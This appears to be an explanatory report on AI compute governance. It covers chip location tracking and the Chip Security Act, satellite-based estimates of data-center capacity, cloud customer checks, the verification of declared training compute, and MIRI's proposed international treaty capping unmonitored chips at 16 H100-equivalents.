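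| Training run | The model's abilities and whatever the developer publishes | Developers | Two sound methods can differ by a factor of 2 | Runs that nobody reports |
| World | Chipmakers' accounts, customs records | Chipmakers and packaging plants | About 5% in one check of the total | Where the chips are |

### Chips

Chipmakers know how many chips they have sold and who bought them, but can lose track of a chip after the first sale. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers containing the company's chips into China.

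Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced a new requirement for neoclouds, companies that buy its GPUs and rent them out. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that neoclouds outside the United States will have to run Nvidia's free Fleet Intelligence software. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location from data that the servers send and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

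The time a chip takes to answer a server at a known place limits how far away the chip can be. At the speed of light in fiber, a chip that answers within a third of a millisecond is at most about 20 miles away. Detours in the network add to the delay, so a chip can seem farther away than it is. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET that 20 miles is the best precision such checks achieve. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not two data centers in one city. Nvidia has not given a start date for the tool, and the 100,000 GPUs it covers are less than 2% of what the company makes in a year.

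Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the bill's options as inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips. Signals would provide evidence that is at least partly independent of the chip's owner, while a company's statement would add little to its sales records.

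The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could meet them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes Foster's account more believable, at least for rough location checks.

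In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects to two details in the version that a House committee passed in March. The bill mentions "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be unannounced, as good inspections must be. It also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman has no legal training, but both points follow from the quoted text.

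*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defense bill with two other export control measures, and Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed. Congress had not yet voted on the final package.

### Sites

A large data center is hard to hide, because it needs a great deal of power and has to get rid of the heat. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to estimate how much power a site's computers can draw, as Cottier and Bye did with the cooling units at Horinger. It then converts the power into computing capacity:

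H100-equivalents = (power of the computers ÷ power per chip) × speed of each chip relative to an H100

The power per chip includes a share of the power used by the server and the network. For an H100, Epoch AI starts from 1,275 watts in a typical server and adds about 14% for other computing equipment, which gives 1,453 watts. If a permit states the power of the whole facility, including cooling, analysts first have to divide it by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.

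The result depends heavily on the type of chip, which nobody can see from above. The table shows how much computing power 100 megawatts of computers would provide with different chips. The first row uses the mix of chips that Cottier and Bye assumed for Horinger, and the others use Epoch AI's figures.

| Chips at the site | Watts per chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | about 1,500 | 66,000 | 48,000 |
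| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 | 69,000 | 69,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 | 115,000 | 75,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 | 48,000 | 121,000 |

An analyst who knew only the power could be wrong by a factor of 2.5. Sales records reduce the possible error because they show which chips the operator was buying when it equipped the building.

In September 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. An earlier count of more than 60 sites covered 27%, so coverage depends partly on how much time analysts spend looking. But even a complete map would not show who uses each site. Analysts know from press reports, not from pictures of the buildings, that Anthropic uses the New Carlisle campus.

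### Customers

Cloud companies know from their billing records who rents their chips. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, a regulator could use these records to assess whether a customer could have trained a large model. The relevant details are the number of chips, the speed of the network between them and the length of the rental. By assuming a utilization rate, the regulator could also estimate the customer's total computing budget.

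The amount of computing a customer rents is only an upper bound on the size of its training run. A customer that rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days can do about 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization, which is the EU threshold. The customer may have trained one model of that size, run a hundred small experiments or served users. Data on traffic between the chips would help distinguish these uses, and cloud companies already collect much of it to monitor performance.

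Identity checks follow the example of banks, which must verify who their customers are to prevent money laundering. Executive Order 14110 required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers who were training highly capable models. *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* describes the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, which would have required each cloud company to keep a written program for verifying its customers' identities. Erben and colleagues add that such checks could cover a customer's corporate structure and ultimate owners, since a company's name may not reveal who controls it.

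The remote-access rule of November 2026 gives exporters and data centers a new reason to ask these questions, but its legal basis is not entirely secure. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a perceived gap in the Commerce Department's powers. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close that gap in January 2026, but Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that the bill still needed the Senate's approval. The November rule licenses the chips instead of the service. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the measures that Scott approved, would also address remote access.

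The license requirement is easiest to enforce against companies that want more chips. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, cites a report that neoclouds must tell Nvidia who their customers are and how much capacity each needs before receiving an allocation. Nvidia declined to comment on the report, but it has announced that it will apply the remote-access rule to GPU servers worldwide. While chips are scarce, a neocloud may worry more about losing Nvidia's goodwill than about being fined.

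A list of the customers a neocloud expects to have is weak evidence of who later receives its computing power. Usage records would show who actually received it. Data centers that already exceed the rule's limit have until February 17, 2027, to comply, so nobody yet knows how well the rule works.

### Declared and undeclared training runs

Erben and colleagues distinguish between verifying the amount of computing that a developer has declared for a model and making sure that nobody has carried out a large training run without declaring it. A regulator needs good records about one developer for the first task, but records about everyone who could have trained such a model for the second.

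To verify a declared amount, the regulator can compare the hardware-based estimate with the one based on the model's design. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that something is wrong. A smaller gap is weak evidence, because the two estimates can differ by a factor of 2 even when the developer is honest. A model near the threshold could therefore be on either side of it.

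Electricity use provides a third estimate. A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilization, which uses 10 gigawatt-hours at Epoch AI's figure for power per chip. On GB200s it would use a little under 6 gigawatt-hours. EU law already requires developers to document their models' energy consumption and training compute, so the regulator can ask for both figures. Comparing them would reveal a large understatement, but not a consistent set of false numbers.

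Records from a cloud company are better evidence than an AI developer's own records because they come from a third party. They help less when one company owns both the cloud and the developer, as Google does. About 75% of data centers are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments. Erben and colleagues suggest starting with a voluntary system in which developers ask their cloud companies for data to prove that they comply.

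One proposal is for developers to notify the regulator when they commit their chips to a run, usually between a few days and two weeks before it starts. By then a developer has tested its methods on a smaller scale and can state the number of chips, the expected utilization and the planned duration. The regulator can later compare this plan with what happened.

Showing that no run is undeclared is much harder. Erben and colleagues would combine identity checks at cloud companies with a map of large clusters. The map would be based on public reports, compulsory disclosure and, as a last resort, satellite images and other surveillance. They expect this to be manageable because relatively few companies have enough chips.

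How easily a regulator can monitor a training run depends on its size. To reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, a developer needs about 3,200 H100s, which draw less than 5 megawatts. Few companies can spend $80 million on chips, but the building that houses them may not look unusual from above. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about 160,000 H100s and more than 230 megawatts over the same period. With a map of the largest sites, a regulator can therefore account for runs near the record size much better than for runs just above the EU threshold. Developers can also divide a run among sites or providers, so the regulator may have to combine several sets of records.

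Other methods help with both tasks. A regulator could estimate a model's training compute from its test results, though the growth of post-training has made this less reliable. Employees may know when a report is false or missing, and EU law protects those who come forward. Under the most thorough proposal, which Shavit published in 2023, chips would record their own activity for inspectors to read, and governments would track the chips from the factory onward. Erben and colleagues note that the technology for this doesn't exist yet.

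### Four records of one fleet

Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic shows how records from different levels can be used to correct each other. Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025 is harder to estimate than OpenAI's because Anthropic did not disclose its power capacity and uses three kinds of chips.

- OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, roughly three quarters of OpenAI's own capacity.
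- Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, only 42% as much as OpenAI.
- The New Carlisle site and another Amazon site in Mississippi, which Anthropic probably uses too, suggest that it had 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents of Amazon's chips alone.
- Amazon said it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in total by early 2026.

The first figure comes from a competitor and is inconsistent with the second. An analyst with only the spending figure would have concluded that Anthropic's fleet was less than half the size of OpenAI's. The chips at the sites account for part of the difference, because Amazon's are cheaper than Nvidia's. Anthropic may also have received much of its capacity late in the year, so it added little to annual spending.

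The number of Trainium2 chips Amazon had deployed provides another check. If Trainium2 chips used half of the 1.4 gigawatts, Anthropic would have been using about 58% of Amazon's total, which is plausible for the chips' largest outside customer. Raising Trainium2's share of Anthropic's power from 20% to 80% only lowers the estimate for the whole fleet from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100-equivalents.

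Comparing these records exposes errors because they come from different people and measure different things. It can also expose smuggling. A seller's records may place a chip in Malaysia, but a location check, an inventory of the data center or customs records from another country could contradict them. A second record copied from the first adds nothing, so a regulator gains more from a utility's figures than from a second form that the same company filled in.

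### Chips made and chips found

At the world level, analysts can compare the chips that companies have sold with the chips they can locate. Sales are fairly well documented. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, so one company's accounts cover about two thirds of the total.

Data on the chips' locations is much less complete. If sales kept growing at recent rates, chipmakers had sold roughly 40 million H100-equivalents by mid-September 2026. If the 86 sites that Epoch AI tracks held 44% of these, about 22 million were somewhere else. Between 9 and 16 million of those may not have been running yet, assuming installation takes three to six months. Most of the rest were probably in smaller data centers that nobody had tried to hide.

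Even a perfect map of sites would leave a large margin of error. Epoch AI's world total was about 5% too low when checked against Huang's shipment figures. An error of that size now amounts to 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Smugglers may have moved about 120,000 chips through Malaysia, or 0.3% of the total. Only records of individual chips could reveal smuggling on that scale, or even one missing cluster large enough to train a leading model, because both are too small to detect by comparing world totals.

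### A treaty limit of 16 chips

Some proposals would make such records compulsory everywhere. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out draft rules for a worldwide ban on AI development above a certain amount of computing, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, has since published a more detailed plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would find the world's AI chips and monitor how their owners use them.

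Under the agreement, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit in the US remote-access rule is 47 times higher, and a single NVL72 rack has 11 times the computing power the agreement would allow. The agreement would also ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

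At 40% utilization, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach the lower of these limits and about five years to reach the higher one. Someone with that many unmonitored chips could therefore break the rule on approval fairly easily, but could hardly carry out a banned run.

Scher and colleagues chose strict limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they consider a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low. They also want to locate existing chips, although new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They don't trust voluntary registration, since the United States and China would each suspect the other of holding chips back. Governments would instead combine sales records, compulsory reports, power data, inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers. At first, inspectors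 would need continuous physical access to the chips.

A fixed number of chips would not stay safe for long if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in two and a half years one H100 could do what 16 can do today, and regulators would eventually have to monitor home computers. To avoid this, the agreement would also restrict research on better AI methods. That restriction is probably its most intrusive part, because inspectors would have to watch and interview researchers as well as count machines.

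Scher and colleagues accept that the plan would hurt the industry and financial markets, give up useful AI abilities and end the American lead. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify accepting these losses. Readers who think the danger is much smaller, or that a less drastic policy could reduce it nearly as much, will weigh the losses differently.

Inspectors with access to the chips could also learn trade or military secrets. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually report what kind of work is running, so that fewer inspections are needed. Until such devices exist, a government would have to let inspectors into its most sensitive data centers or leave some of those data centers out of the monitoring system.

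The agreement would also concentrate power, because it would gather AI hardware in a limited number of facilities and give a council, at first made up only of the United States and China, authority over who may use it. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse this, and propose narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries. They consider the alternative worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence if there is no agreement. This answers the objection only if someone is likely to build such a system soon and keep control of it. Otherwise, the agreement would concentrate power more than going without one.
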